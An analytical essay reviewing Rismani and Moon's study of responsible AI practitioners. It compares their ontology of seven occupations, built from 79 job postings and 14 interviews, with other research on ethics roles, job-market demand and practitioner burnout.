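# Shalaleh Rismani and AJung Moon on the roles and skills of responsible AI practitioners

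## Why Rismani and Moon set out to define the job

In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and AJung Moon of McGill University in Montreal study the people companies employ to make artificial intelligence (AI) ethical and safe. They examined 79 job postings from 2020 to 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They sorted the work into seven occupations and listed the responsibilities, skills, qualifications and personal qualities for each. They call this classification of jobs and their requirements an ontology.

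Moon works in McGill's department of electrical and computer engineering. Rismani, now a postdoctoral researcher at the university, also applies safety engineering to machine learning. Her profile page at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, lists a publication that applies failure mode and effects analysis to a tool judges use to assess the risk of reoffending. Engineers have used this method since 1949 to work out in advance how a device might fail.

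Rismani and Moon use the term "responsible AI practitioner" for anyone in industry, including nonprofits, whose job is to understand and address the ethical and social effects of AI systems, whatever their job title. As worded, this definition excludes a professor of AI ethics, as well as an engineer who objects to a product out of conviction but has no such duty in the job.

Rismani and Moon wanted to know what roles and responsibilities these practitioners have in industry, and what skills, qualifications and personal qualities they need. They asked because employers were creating the positions without a clear idea of their function, people hoping to enter the field could not tell what to learn, and teachers had no basis for setting learning objectives.

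The paper has two rather different versions. Rismani and Moon posted an unfinished draft on 8 May 2022 under the title *What does it mean to be an AI Ethicist: An ontology of existing roles*. They revised it on 19 July 2023 and presented the finished version that August at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. Both versions use the same 14 interviews, but the later title replaces "AI ethicist" with "responsible AI practitioner" and "existing roles" with "roles and skills". Dropping "ethicist" seems sensible, since the word suggests a moral philosopher and many of these practitioners are managers or policy analysts.

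### Earlier descriptions of the job

Companies were already hiring AI ethicists when Olivia Gambelin, a practising AI ethicist, offered what she called a preliminary definition of the profession in *Brave* (Gambelin, 2020). She began with what an ethicist is, then added the responsibilities that come with working in industry, and concluded that bravery is the fundamental characteristic. Wright (2021), in a summary of *Brave* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that the ethicist may be the only person in the room who objects to a product that would earn a healthy profit, and may become the scapegoat if it never launches. An ethicist also has to understand how the particular system works, from design to deployment, and knowing the industry matters more than knowing every ethical theory. The ethicist must then present a judgement with enough empathy that colleagues do not become defensive.

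Gambelin told Analytics India Magazine that the emphasis on bravery came from talking with other AI ethicists, who often raised it. In Gambelin's view, even the best-designed ethics charter achieves nothing if the person who wrote it is afraid to speak in the meeting. This is believable as a report of what the work feels like, but it rests on informal conversations and is much less useful to someone who has to write a job advertisement or plan a course. The amount of bravery needed must also depend on the employer, since an ethicist with recognized authority to stop a launch would need less.

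Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, had already studied the question more systematically. They combined ethnographic fieldwork with interviews of 17 people at well-known technology companies, all with more than 1,000 employees and with headquarters or sizeable offices in California. They called the people they studied "ethics owners". In corporate speech, the owner of a project oversees it across the organization without being the only person responsible for it. People who own legal matters or security in the same companies inherit established practices and ways of judging success, but ethics owners had neither, and no clear outside regulation to work from.

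Many of the 17 people struggled to say how their companies defined ethics, or where in the hierarchy responsibility for it belonged. Ethics work is closely related to legal review, corporate social responsibility, content moderation, policy, research and product design. One of the 17, at a company that sells software to other businesses, described the work as a kind of translation of outside norms into something the company can act on. Her example was turning the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening out problematic clients.

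In a longer report for the research institute Data & Society, Moss and Metcalf (2020), in *Ethics Owners*, described six tensions in the role:

- The owner's personal ethics do not always match the company's.
- It is easier to argue for a change that limits harm than for one that benefits users.
- Standard practice differs between companies that sell to consumers and companies that sell to businesses, and the owner's approach has to differ with it.
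- The usual metrics of Silicon Valley often fail to capture the effect of the work.
- Companies hold information about their users only, although the owner has to understand effects on everyone.
- Ethical harms depend on context, while the industry is good at solutions that scale.

Moss and Metcalf found that ethics owners work around these tensions rather than resolve them, while protecting the company's profits.

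This research explains well why the job is hard, but it explains less about how such jobs differ. Fifteen of the 17 people whom Metcalf and colleagues interviewed were team leaders or principals, and most had strong backgrounds in computer science, so the research describes fairly senior staff at large companies in one part of the world. The single category "ethics owner" could also cover both a junior analyst who tests a model for bias and an executive who negotiates with the legal department, though they would need quite different training.

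The case for separating these practitioners comes from a criticism of how universities teach AI ethics. In *You Can't Sit With Us*, Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) argued that this teaching relies on an "exclusionary pedagogy", in which computer scientists distil ethics into a form that suits computational methods and engage little with knowledge from the humanities and social sciences. This produces the myth of the "ethics unicorn", a single person, usually a technologist, expected to master every discipline the work involves.

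If no one person can do all of this, a company needs several people with different training, and somebody has to work out who does what. Rismani and Moon divide the field into occupations in response to that problem, but the division doesn't automatically solve it. If the list of requirements under each occupation is long enough, each can still require more than one person can do, so the contents of the lists matter as much as the number of occupations.

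### Competency frameworks and a missing entry

Rismani and Moon defined the job using a competency framework, a format they borrowed from human resources and education. A competency is a skill, a piece of knowledge or a behaviour that a person needs to do a job well, and a competency framework is a structured list that links occupations to the competencies they need. A recruiter can use it to write an advertisement or plan an interview, and a college can use it to decide what a course should teach.

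O*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, contained 923 occupations when Rismani and Moon searched it. ESCO, the European Commission's equivalent, contained 3,008 occupations and 13,890 skills. Both barely covered responsible AI jobs. General databases tend to add an occupation only once it is reasonably common and has a recognizable name, and these jobs were new and went by many titles. A recruiter or course designer who searched either database would have found almost nothing about them.

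Montreal was a more promising place to look because the Pôle montréalais d'enseignement supérieur en intelligence artificielle (PIA) funded six projects on AI competencies, by Rismani and Moon's count. PIA helps the city's colleges and universities keep their programmes in line with industry's needs and draws attention to the social and ethical side of AI. The acknowledgements in Concordia University and Dawson College's *Artificial Intelligence Competency Framework* (2021) give a figure of 14, which includes training projects as well as frameworks.

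The Concordia and Dawson team divided AI work into technical, business and human domains, and chose to write ethical competencies into all three rather than give ethics its own domain. In the part on preparing data, for instance, learners must be able to filter records, fill in missing values, and check that the filtering has not excluded marginalized communities. The part on analysing datasets includes the example of a facial recognition dataset collected in France, which would need significant updates before being used in South Korea.

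This is a good way to make ethics part of everybody's work, but it is little help in defining a specialist. Concordia University and Dawson College wanted to define the competencies that all AI practitioners require, and said explicitly that they were not defining them for any specific role.

Another PIA project dealt with ethics alone. In *Former à l'éthique de l'IA en enseignement supérieur*, Bruneault, Sabourin Laflamme and Mondoux (2022) wanted to establish what a student should be able to do after a college or university course in AI ethics. They reviewed the literature, surveyed the courses offered in Quebec and interviewed 26 experts, including Moon, about how they taught, which teaching methods looked promising and what a satisfactory course should contain. Going by their listed affiliations, 24 of the experts worked at universities or colleges, one at a company called Waverly and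 one at a public commission on ethics in science and technology.

Bruneault and colleagues define competence in AI ethics as the ability to act autonomously and responsibly in ethical situations that involve AI systems, by drawing willingly on appropriate resources, both one's own and those of other people. They divide this ability into three components:

- **Sensitivity:** recognizing that a situation has an ethical side.
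- **Reflection:** analysing the problem and working out what to do.
- **Dialogue:** setting out a position, testing it against others and coordinating action with other people.

A student exercises each of the three components in four fields: the technical workings of AI systems, the moral dilemmas they raise, their social and economic context, and the laws and professional codes that apply to them. This gives 12 dimensions. For sensitivity in the technical field, for example, the student should be able to spot when the way a system works itself raises an ethical issue.

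Bruneault and colleagues consulted teachers, who described what any student ought to be able to do, whether in health, law, computing or media studies. Their framework therefore describes one competence for everyone and does not distinguish a manager's job from a policy analyst's. Rismani and Moon began with what employers advertise and what people in the jobs do, which makes it possible to separate occupations. Bruneault and colleagues thought their framework might also serve for training in companies and the civil service, and it may, but they had very little evidence from either.

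Bruneault and colleagues deliberately speak of *being* competent in ethics rather than *having* competencies. They hold that ethical competence cannot be reduced to knowing theories, following rules or internalizing a profession's obligations, and that it includes reflecting on whether the rules are valid. A list of skills for each occupation is hard to reconcile with that view, because someone could have every skill on the list and still fail to notice an ethical problem.

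Taking industry's needs as the standard has another drawback. One person Metcalf and colleagues interviewed remarked that ethics never earns a company money but "can save you a lot of money". An employer with that outlook may ask for people who reduce the company's exposure when the public would be better served by people who challenge its products. A framework based on employers' requests will carry over some of their priorities. This drawback seems acceptable for Rismani and Moon's purpose, because graduates have to find work in the jobs that exist, but "what the job requires" should be read as what companies required at the time.

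### How much of a framework they attempted

For the method, Rismani and Moon drew on Seema Sanghi, a management writer who describes the making of a competency framework in five steps:

1. Define the purpose of a position.
2. Identify the competencies that predict superior performance in it.
3. Validate those competencies.
4. Put the framework into use.
5. Keep it up to date.

Rismani and Moon take up only the first two. They did not test the ontology against the records of people doing the work or try it in a company's hiring. The ontology covers 2020 to 2022, and they made no provision for updating it. These limits are reasonable for a first attempt to define jobs that the big databases barely covered.

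The second step is harder than it looks, however, because it requires some measure of how good practitioners are. A competency that predicts superior performance is one that good practitioners have and mediocre ones lack. Job postings and interviews are sensible places to start, but they show only what employers believe they want and what practitioners believe they use. Neither measures performance, so the competencies in the ontology are candidates that still need Sanghi's third step.

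That step would be unusually difficult here. Moss and Metcalf had found that the measures companies rely on often miss the effect of ethics owners' work, and that the owners had to devise new measures. A salesperson's results appear in the accounts, but when a responsible AI practitioner persuades a team to drop a harmful feature, the result is a harm that did not happen, and few employers have a way to record that.

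## What employers ask for in job postings

In *What does it mean to be an AI Ethicist*, the draft of their study, Rismani and Moon (2022) explain how they collected job postings for responsible AI practitioners. Every two months from March 2020 to March 2022, they searched LinkedIn, Indeed and SimplyHired for openings for AI ethics leads, responsible AI leads, AI ethics researchers, data or AI ethicists, and researchers or engineers in fairness or transparency.

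These searches often returned irrelevant jobs, so Rismani and Moon added postings from referrals and mailing lists. Their sources included a list for researchers on fairness in machine learning, a list for roboticists, and the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

To be included, a posting had to date from those two years, because older advertisements are hard to recover. The job had to be in industry or involve work with industry partners. It also had to involve putting AI ethics into practice, which ruled out research-only jobs. The published paper reports 94 postings gathered and 79 analysed. The draft has 84, and some of its counts for individual occupations also differ from the published ones.

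After reading all the postings, the lead researcher wrote a coding scheme, a set of labels for passages of text. Most of the labels are standard in competency frameworks: title, responsibilities, education, experience, knowledge, skills, communication and attitudes. A requirement of five years of management experience counts as experience, and a request for a confident leader counts as an attitude. Rismani and Moon added two labels, one for the culture and values the company advertises and one for experience working across disciplines.

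A student researcher then tried the scheme on 10% of the postings, about eight. The lead researcher revised the scheme and coded the whole set alone. This check could expose an unclear label, but the draft doesn't report how often the two coders agreed. Their agreement matters because some of the sorting required judgement. For example, the draft lists "director of product" under managers but "director product management" under directors, and it lists "head of public policy" under policy analysts.

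### The seven occupations

| Occupation | Postings | Main duties | Main skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | Run a research programme on topics such as fairness, explainability and safety; study the company's own problems; report the findings inside and outside it | Programming; analysis and synthesis; leading other researchers; writing and speaking |
| Researcher in law, philosophy and social science | 14 | Assess the ethics or impact of products; advise on policy and standards; translate policy into practice | Qualitative and quantitative methods; facilitation; knowledge of law and policy; familiarity with how companies develop AI |
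| Data scientist | 10 | Prepare data; build models and test them for fairness and transparency; interpret regulations | Advanced analysis; R, Python and SQL; familiarity with audits and impact assessments |
| Engineer | 8 | Build tools and workflows that test models for bias, explainability, safety and alignment | Software development; machine learning; system safety |
| Manager | 7 | Bring responsible AI practices into products; launch new programmes; build up the organization's capacity | Business acumen; setting priorities; engaging stakeholders; practical grasp of the AI life cycle |
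| Policy analyst | 4 | Analyse policies and put them into effect in the organization; deal with policymakers and regulators | Knowledge of laws and precedents; interpreting policy; team building; familiarity with AI |
| Director | 4 | Set the strategy for adopting AI ethics principles across the company; build up its capacity | Building relationships; technical know-how; management; knowledge of policy and standards |

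Another seven postings fitted none of these occupations. Two were for data ethicists and two for dataset leads, who curate data with fairness and bias in mind. The others were for a communication specialist, a user experience designer and a safety specialist to test systems based on large language models for errors. Rismani and Moon call these occupations emerging and did not list competencies for each because they had too few examples. These seven and the 71 postings in the table add up to 78, one fewer than the published total of 79.

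Employers wanted a PhD mainly for research. In most technical researcher postings, they asked for one in computer science or a related field. In just over half of the postings for the other group of researchers, they asked for a PhD, usually in a subject such as law, policy, cognitive psychology or digital anthropology. Data scientists generally needed only a bachelor's degree in a quantitative subject, although employers preferred a higher degree. None of the engineer postings specified a degree, and only one of the director postings did.

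When employers asked for less education, they usually asked for a lot of experience. They expected data scientists to have worked with large language models and put responsible AI principles into practice. They required managers to have substantial technical experience and to have done ethical or social responsibility work at a fast-paced technology company. Few people could have had much experience of this kind by 2022, when many of these jobs were new.

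Employers did not always require expertise in AI ethics. About a third of the technical researcher postings required expert knowledge of both machine learning and AI ethics. Another third required machine learning, with AI ethics as a bonus. In the rest, employers asked mainly for AI ethics and seem to have assumed that a computer scientist would know machine learning.

Employers wanted good communication in almost every occupation, but they meant different things by it. Technical researchers had to publish papers and explain their findings to product teams and executives. Employers stressed working across disciplines and departments in nearly every posting for researchers in law, philosophy and social science. Directors had to influence stakeholders and explain complex ideas to people without technical training. Employers hiring engineers wrote comparatively little about communication and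 more about attitude. They wanted people who got results, learned quickly and would take on work outside their job description.

Employers also wanted researchers in law, philosophy and social science to have some programming, advanced analysis and data visualization skills, and a few asked for more advanced machine learning. These researchers also had to run workshops, engage stakeholders, manage projects and keep up with regulation. Rismani and Moon acknowledge that people with this range of expertise are hard to recruit. Such a person would be close to the "ethics unicorn" that Raji and colleagues criticized.

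According to the director postings, a good candidate would challenge the status quo but also show a clear commitment to the company's values. The draft treats this commitment as the most important quality because directors set the tone for everyone else. The two demands are compatible at a company whose stated values are sound and whose leaders act on them, but at other companies a director may have to choose between them.

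### Weaknesses of the sample

The two groups of researchers account for 38 of the 79 postings, but researchers probably made up a smaller share of practitioners in industry. Two of the search terms contained the word "researcher", and mailing lists for academics circulate research jobs. A bank hiring someone to check its credit models would have little reason to advertise on those lists.

The sample probably underrepresents safety jobs. Rismani and Moon say that "AI safety" often appears in the titles of responsible AI jobs, but they did not search for "safety" or "alignment". A safety job could enter the sample only if it matched another search term or came through a referral, perhaps from 80,000 Hours, which has long promoted careers in AI safety. The table shows that some engineers and researchers worked on safety, but it includes only one safety specialist, which is not a reliable indication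 of how many such jobs existed.

In the draft, five of the nine engineer postings came from one company, so the engineer entry reflects fewer employers than postings. The published version has eight engineer postings, and unless most of that company's were removed, its recruiters wrote much of the evidence for the occupation. The other postings described similar responsibilities, which is somewhat reassuring. Policy analysts and directors have only four postings each, so a single unusual employer could have changed either entry.

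The number of relevant postings rose considerably over the two years, and many of the technical researcher jobs appeared in the last six months. The sample therefore leans towards late 2021 and early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

The postings may also list more requirements than employers insist on. Several managers Rismani and Moon interviewed got their jobs without all the experience listed in manager postings. The postings may omit other qualities that matter, such as the bravery Gambelin describes, since few companies would advertise for someone willing to obstruct a profitable launch.

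### Counting skills across millions of postings

Researchers can use a sample of 79 to describe kinds of job, but not to measure demand for them. Wiese, Rathinam and colleagues (2025), in *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, tried to measure demand in the United States with data from Lightcast, a company that collects job postings from more than 65,000 websites. They first used 72 keywords for AI skills to select 4,457,851 postings from 2018 to 2023, then searched these for 30 keywords related to ethics and 58 related to governance.

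They drew up the ethics and governance lists by asking OpenAI's GPT-4 for suggestions, adding terms from earlier research, and revising the result over several rounds with expert review. The ethics terms included fairness, bias, transparency and privacy. The governance terms included compliance, risk management, oversight and stakeholder engagement. Their contract with Lightcast prevents them from publishing the final lists, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the count or check which keywords matched too many postings.

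Wiese and colleagues found ethics skills in 388,107 postings and governance skills in 367,439. Because 114,913 postings had both, 640,633 had at least one, or about 14% of the AI postings. They report that the share of AI postings with ethics and governance skills rose from around 6% in 2018 to around 10% five years later. The overall share could not be 14% if the yearly share rose steadily from 6% to 10%, so the yearly percentages presumably describe ethics and governance separately.

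The number of AI postings nearly doubled between 2018 and 2022, then fell almost to its 2018 level in 2023, possibly because of layoffs in the technology sector. Postings that asked for ethics or governance skills fell less, so their higher share of AI postings in 2023 partly reflects the drop in other AI postings. Employers still advertised more of these jobs in 2023 than in 2018.

To find out which skills were characteristic of the jobs, Wiese and colleagues used the location quotient, a measure that economists normally use to show how far an industry is concentrated in a region. Here it compares how common a skill is in one group of postings with how common it is in all postings:

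LQ = (k ÷ n) ÷ (P ÷ N)

For AI ethics, *k* is the number of AI ethics postings that ask for the skill, and *n* is the total number of AI ethics postings. *P* is the number of postings of any kind that ask for the skill, and *N* is the number of all postings, about 39 million in 2023. A skill that appears in 4% of AI ethics postings and 1% of all postings has a location quotient of 4. Wiese and colleagues treat any skill with a value above 1 as a core competency.

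By this measure, AI ethics postings stood out for combining technology, research, strategy, management, policy and regulation. AI governance postings had less science and more project management, operations and leadership. This fits the ontology's division between technical occupations and management or policy occupations.

However, the term "core competency" overstates what this test shows, because the location quotient measures how distinctive a skill is to AI ethics postings rather than how much the job depends on it. A skill listed in 90% of AI ethics postings and 80% of all postings would have a location quotient of only about 1.1, even if it were essential. The test also compares AI ethics jobs with every kind of job, including nursing and driving. A comparison with other AI jobs would have been more informative, because technical skills would score highly in almost any group of AI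 postings. Regulatory skills were bound to score highly too, because the postings were selected partly by terms such as "compliance".

Computer and information research scientists had the highest share of postings asking for AI ethics skills, at nearly 5% in 2023. Financial specialists had the highest share for governance skills. Finance and insurance was the leading industry for both, followed by information, manufacturing, and professional, scientific and technical services. In the leading industries, the share of all postings that asked for these skills rose from about 0.25% to 0.5% over the period.

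### Why the counts differ so much

Wiese and colleagues estimate that employers posted more than 100,000 jobs a year requiring AI ethics or governance skills, while Rismani and Moon worked hard to find 94 relevant postings in two years. They were not trying to count every job, but the numbers differ mainly because the studies included different kinds of jobs. Rismani and Moon looked for jobs devoted to responsible AI, whereas Wiese and colleagues included any AI job that asked for a relevant skill, such as a data science job requiring some knowledge of privacy law. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that most people in these jobs would not have a title such as "AI Governance Lead", and that their analysis does not fully separate specialists from people for whom ethics or governance is a small part of the job.

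A narrower search of the same company's data gave a very different impression. For Lightcast's *Few Employers Ask for “Ethical AI” Skills in Job Postings*, analysts searched more than 184 million postings from 2019 to 2023 for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" combined with "ethical", "ethics", "responsible" or "trustworthy". They found few matches and concluded that concern about ethical AI had not yet spread through companies from top to bottom.

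More recent counts also depend on the definition. Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched AI postings in 22 countries for phrases such as "responsible AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety". The average share of postings with such phrases rose from almost zero in 2019 to 0.9% in the year to March 2025. It was 1% in the United States, 1.2% in the United Kingdom and 1.7% in the Netherlands. These figures measure explicit demand better than the 10% in Wiese and colleagues' study, although they too include jobs in which responsible AI is a minor duty.

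In the United States, legal jobs had the highest share of AI postings with phrases about responsible AI, at 3.5%. Banking and finance had 2.3%, as did research and development. Hiring Lab found no correlation between the strength of a country's AI legislation and its share of responsible AI postings, and suggested that companies may be protecting their reputations. Multinationals also tend to use the same advertisement in several countries, which would hide some of the effect of national law. The high figures for finance and law still suggest that industry regulation matters, since employers in those fields already have to show that they follow rules.

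In 2025, 0.05% of all US job postings listed "AI ethics, governance, and regulations" skills, and 2.56% listed AI skills of any kind, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Ethics, governance or regulatory skills therefore appeared in about 2% of AI postings. California had 170,881 AI postings that year, or 17.18% of the national total, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary by the company that supplied the data. These figures imply about 995,000 AI postings nationally, of which about 20,000 listed ethics, governance or regulatory skills.

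This is roughly a fifth of Wiese and colleagues' annual figure, even though both come from Lightcast's data and the later year had high demand for AI skills. The two numbers don't show that demand fell. Hiring Lab, which used one definition throughout, found that growth accelerated from 2024. When planning a course or a career, it is safer to rely on the trend than on any single total, and to check whether a total counts specialists or everyone who needs a little of the skill.

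Some of the newer work has gone to people whom the search terms of 2020 to 2022 would have missed. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026) analysed 1,143 US privacy postings collected from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. The term "artificial intelligence" appeared in 51% of them, and 68 had "AI" in the title. Employers had often added AI to an existing job, as in "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". The 51% probably overstates the change, because it would include postings that mention a company's AI products only in passing, but the titles are stronger evidence.

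These employers also asked for communication more often than any technical skill. Yener and colleagues counted 1,030 mentions of communication and 856 of collaboration, while Python appeared in 96 postings. They did not check the accuracy of their automated text search, though an error large enough to reverse that difference seems unlikely. The most common job title was privacy counsel, with 59 postings. Rismani and Moon's ontology includes researchers who study law and analysts who interpret policy, but none of its seven occupations clearly covers a practising lawyer who advises a company on its AI products.

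## What people in these jobs say about them

To learn about the work from people who already did it, Rismani and Moon recruited 14 practitioners by email between April and October 2021. They found candidates through the lead researcher's professional contacts, through searches much like those they used for job postings, and among people from industry who had presented papers at two AI ethics conferences. Everyone had to have spent at least three months in the role. According to the 2022 draft, the list had 85 candidates, 15% responded, and nobody received payment.

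The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered the person's background and current role, their projects, the skills and values they relied on, and the future of the field. Rismani and Moon also asked interviewees what they would look for in a replacement, which is a good way to separate what a job needs from what its current holder happens to have. They collected no demographic data, so readers cannot tell from the study whether women, for example, experience the work differently from men.

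Working alone, the lead researcher conducted all 14 interviews and coded the transcripts twice. She first applied the labels from the job postings, then did a thematic analysis, which involves labelling passages with codes and grouping them into themes. She drafted codes from half of the interviews, refined them into ten themes and applied those to the full set. The draft acknowledges that the themes represent her perspective.

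The interviewees' jobs differed considerably from those in the postings. Seven of the interviewees were managers or directors, compared with only 11 of the 79 postings. The others were three researchers in law, philosophy and social science, two technical researchers, two consultants and one policy analyst. These figures add up to 15, so one person may appear under two headings. Rismani and Moon interviewed no engineers or data scientists, so their entries for those two occupations rely entirely on the postings.

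Interviews like these are good evidence of how practitioners understand their work and which difficulties they notice, but they can't reliably show how common a difficulty is or whether a practitioner changed a product. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) acknowledge a similar limit in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, for which they interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems for combating human trafficking. They heard people explain and justify their decisions but did not observe the systems being developed or used.

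### Backgrounds that employers did not advertise for

When employers named a degree in a manager posting, it was usually a technical one, such as computer science or software engineering. All five managers Rismani and Moon interviewed had at least a master's degree, but three had studied non-technical subjects such as philosophy, media studies or policy. Those three had taught themselves AI ethics by reading the literature and getting to know people in the field. The other two had technical backgrounds and long industry experience, and had also learned about ethics on their own initiative.

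The mismatch is based on only three people and the few manager postings that named a degree. One employer would also have accepted a degree in corporate social responsibility, legal affairs or technology policy.

There may be a second mismatch, between the job postings and the backgrounds of the researchers in law, philosophy and social science. In their draft, Rismani and Moon describe these backgrounds as a master's degree in sociotechnical systems, a law degree combined with statistics, and a master's degree in cognitive systems. They call them "relatively consistent" with the postings, but employers often asked for a PhD and the draft mentions none among the three.

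This is probably because many of the interviewees had created their own roles or were the first to hold them, and so had never answered a job advertisement. The draft describes one who had researched technology and policy at a university before joining a company where nobody discussed the implications of the AI it used. This person started conversations with colleagues, followed the international debate and gave presentations alongside their main job. The company eventually created a formal role in AI policy and governance to keep up with regulation.

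Another interviewee in the draft earned a bachelor's degree in statistics, trained as a lawyer, worked at technology companies and gradually moved into research on data policy. They did not know then that employers would one day value this combination. Most of these people could not take a course in AI ethics when they were students, so an employer who required one would have had almost nobody to hire.

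The way Rismani and Moon recruited interviewees may also explain part of the mismatch. Conferences on AI ethics attract people from the humanities and social sciences, and a researcher's contacts are likely to include people who enjoy talking to researchers. Employers may also have asked for more than they expected to get. The career stories make the first explanation the most convincing, at least for the managers, but only interviews with people who answered the advertisements could settle the question. The answer matters to philosophy graduates today, who may find it harder to enter the field than the pioneers did.

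Teaching oneself also has limits. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. In more than 120 of them, researchers reported that even people responsible for this work often lacked the expertise or training to do it well. Some practitioners, for instance, tried to make a model fair by deleting data on people's sex, which often fails because other details, such as work history, can reveal it. Others ran every fairness test in a software package without understanding which ones suited their system.

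Rismani and Moon's interviewees believed that their unusual mixtures of skills had qualified them for their roles. They may well have been right, but nobody tested their knowledge, and self-taught people have difficulty knowing what they have missed.

### Translators and advocates

Interviewees often described themselves to Rismani and Moon as translators between disciplines. Their main example was having to explain a statistician's view of fairness to a lawyer, and vice versa.

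Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women. A lawyer may worry that the tool recommends women at only three quarters of the rate for men, which is below the four-fifths ratio that US regulators use as a warning sign of discrimination. A statistician may reply that the tool recommends 80% of the qualified men and 80% of the qualified women, so it treats qualified people equally. Both calculations can be correct, since the share of applicants who are qualified may differ between the two groups. The translator has to show each of them what the other is measuring before the company can decide which measure should matter.

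The interviewees found this translation work interesting, but it sometimes led to conflict and required patience. Metcalf and colleagues heard about a different kind, in which an ethics owner turns outside norms into company guidelines. Deng and colleagues found plenty of demand for both. In the studies they reviewed, engineers and data scientists often lacked training in explaining the results of fairness tests to managers and compliance staff, while people from ethics, law and design struggled to turn principles into instructions an engineer could follow. Many product managers and compliance staff also felt unprepared to translate, so experience in management or policy evidently does not make someone good at it.

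Translation also cannot resolve every disagreement. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed someone whose organization runs a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation. Because an abuser might be watching the screen, the chatbot requires no account, does not collect users' internet addresses and has a button for leaving quickly. An investigator who works with intelligence from the dark web thought of privacy mainly as keeping collected data secure and was willing to use any data that might expose exploitation. These two people could understand each other perfectly and still disagree, because one wants to avoid exposing victims and the other wants to find them.

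Do-Ngoc and Carmel also found that people with experience of several settings were especially likely to question their own assumptions. One, who had worked in both academia and law enforcement, objected to a system that gave priority only to women and children, because under it a man could never count as highly vulnerable. This somewhat supports the belief among Rismani and Moon's interviewees that a mixed background helps. But Do-Ngoc and Carmel stress that people also needed time, resources and a mandate to act on their doubts.

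Many of Rismani and Moon's interviewees also had to advocate for AI ethics at work. Colleagues asked them, "Why do we need to pay for ethics assessments?" and wanted to know what AI ethics could add to a start-up. Managers had a particularly hard time because they often had to work out what an ethical product or programme would mean at their company, and how to measure their own progress, before there was anything to manage. Researchers and analysts found this easier because exploration is already part of their work.

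The policy analyst said the job required the courage to keep challenging the status quo over a long period, which is close to Gambelin's account of the profession. Other interviewees emphasized listening and building relationships. Researchers who interviewed 25 AI ethics practitioners for a Stanford HAI policy brief heard much the same. Without much support from senior leaders, the practitioners relied on persuasion and diplomacy to win over engineers and product managers. An advocate's success in such a company depends heavily on personal skill and the goodwill of colleagues who can refuse.

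The demands of the job can also conflict. In *The challenges of being an in-house AI ethicist*, Burema (2025) describes having to be an auditor, educator, researcher and collaborator at the same time while working as an ethicist at an academic institution. The three main challenges were ambiguous objectives, conflicts of interest and disagreements between disciplines about what counts as knowledge. Conflicts of interest can arise because an ethicist who collaborates on a project may also have to audit it. Burema suggests treating the job as ethnographic fieldwork, in which the ethicist keeps questioning their own position in the institution. This is one person's experience outside industry, but the managers Rismani and Moon interviewed also had to cope with unclear objectives.

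### Exhaustion and scarce resources

Interviewees said that company leaders were not always willing to spend much on AI ethics, which left the people already doing the work exhausted. Rismani and Moon report that this was especially true at small and medium-sized technology companies. The draft mentions only exhaustion, while the phrase in the published paper is "exhaustion and burn-out". Interviewees expected the situation to improve as regulation developed.

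Neither version gives the number of people who described exhaustion, and none of the listed interview questions is about workload or stress. The study may also understate the problem, because Rismani and Moon interviewed only people who still held these jobs, which excluded anyone who had burned out and left.

Later research shows that the complaint is common. In more than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Teams were short of staff, and designers and policy specialists often had insecure jobs. People took on work beyond their formal roles to keep projects going, which researchers often identified as a cause of burnout. Practitioners also had to fit their evaluations into product teams' schedules, and some had time for only a superficial bias check. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies, as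 Rismani and Moon's interviewees had suggested.

For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who design, develop or govern AI systems, and reports "emotional and moral fatigue" as a supplementary finding. The term is useful because it covers more than long hours. Some practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review worried that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise, which a larger team would not necessarily change.

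These findings are less independent than the number of studies might suggest. Deng and colleagues' review includes Rismani and Moon's paper, and 106 of its 161 studies used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Researchers who ask practitioners about challenges will naturally hear about them. The agreement across so many companies is still persuasive evidence that support is often weak, but we can't infer from the number of papers what proportion of practitioners are burning out.

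### Specialists or a duty for everyone

Rismani and Moon's interviewees disagreed about the future of these jobs. Some expected that everyone in a company would eventually have to understand the ethical issues in their own work, or at least know when to ask for help. Many others thought companies would still need dedicated specialists, although people with both an interdisciplinary background and industry experience were hard to find. Some companies had instead assembled teams from different disciplines and trained them on the job, so they didn't need to find an "ethics unicorn" who already had both. The support for specialist roles is not surprising, since all the interviewees held such roles.

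Companies have since moved towards using specialists. Deng and colleagues found that studies published up to 2022 often described improvised work by individual advocates, some of whom discovered bias in a model by chance. Studies from 2023 onwards more often described dedicated positions and established procedures for testing fairness, explaining models and documenting them. At some companies, good documentation counted towards an employee's performance targets.

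The date of this change is less certain than it looks, because papers often appear years after the research. Deng and colleagues also cite Rismani and Moon as evidence that specialized engineers and data scientists exist, although Rismani and Moon knew of those roles only from job postings. Vaast's study is better evidence that attitudes changed. Vaast returned in 2023 to the 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020, and they described a broader shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

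Even as awareness of responsible AI grows, some people may not do the work. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organization in 2023. A team there wrote templates and training materials on responsible AI, but most data scientists ignored them. One data scientist filled in a form but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up only once, in passing.

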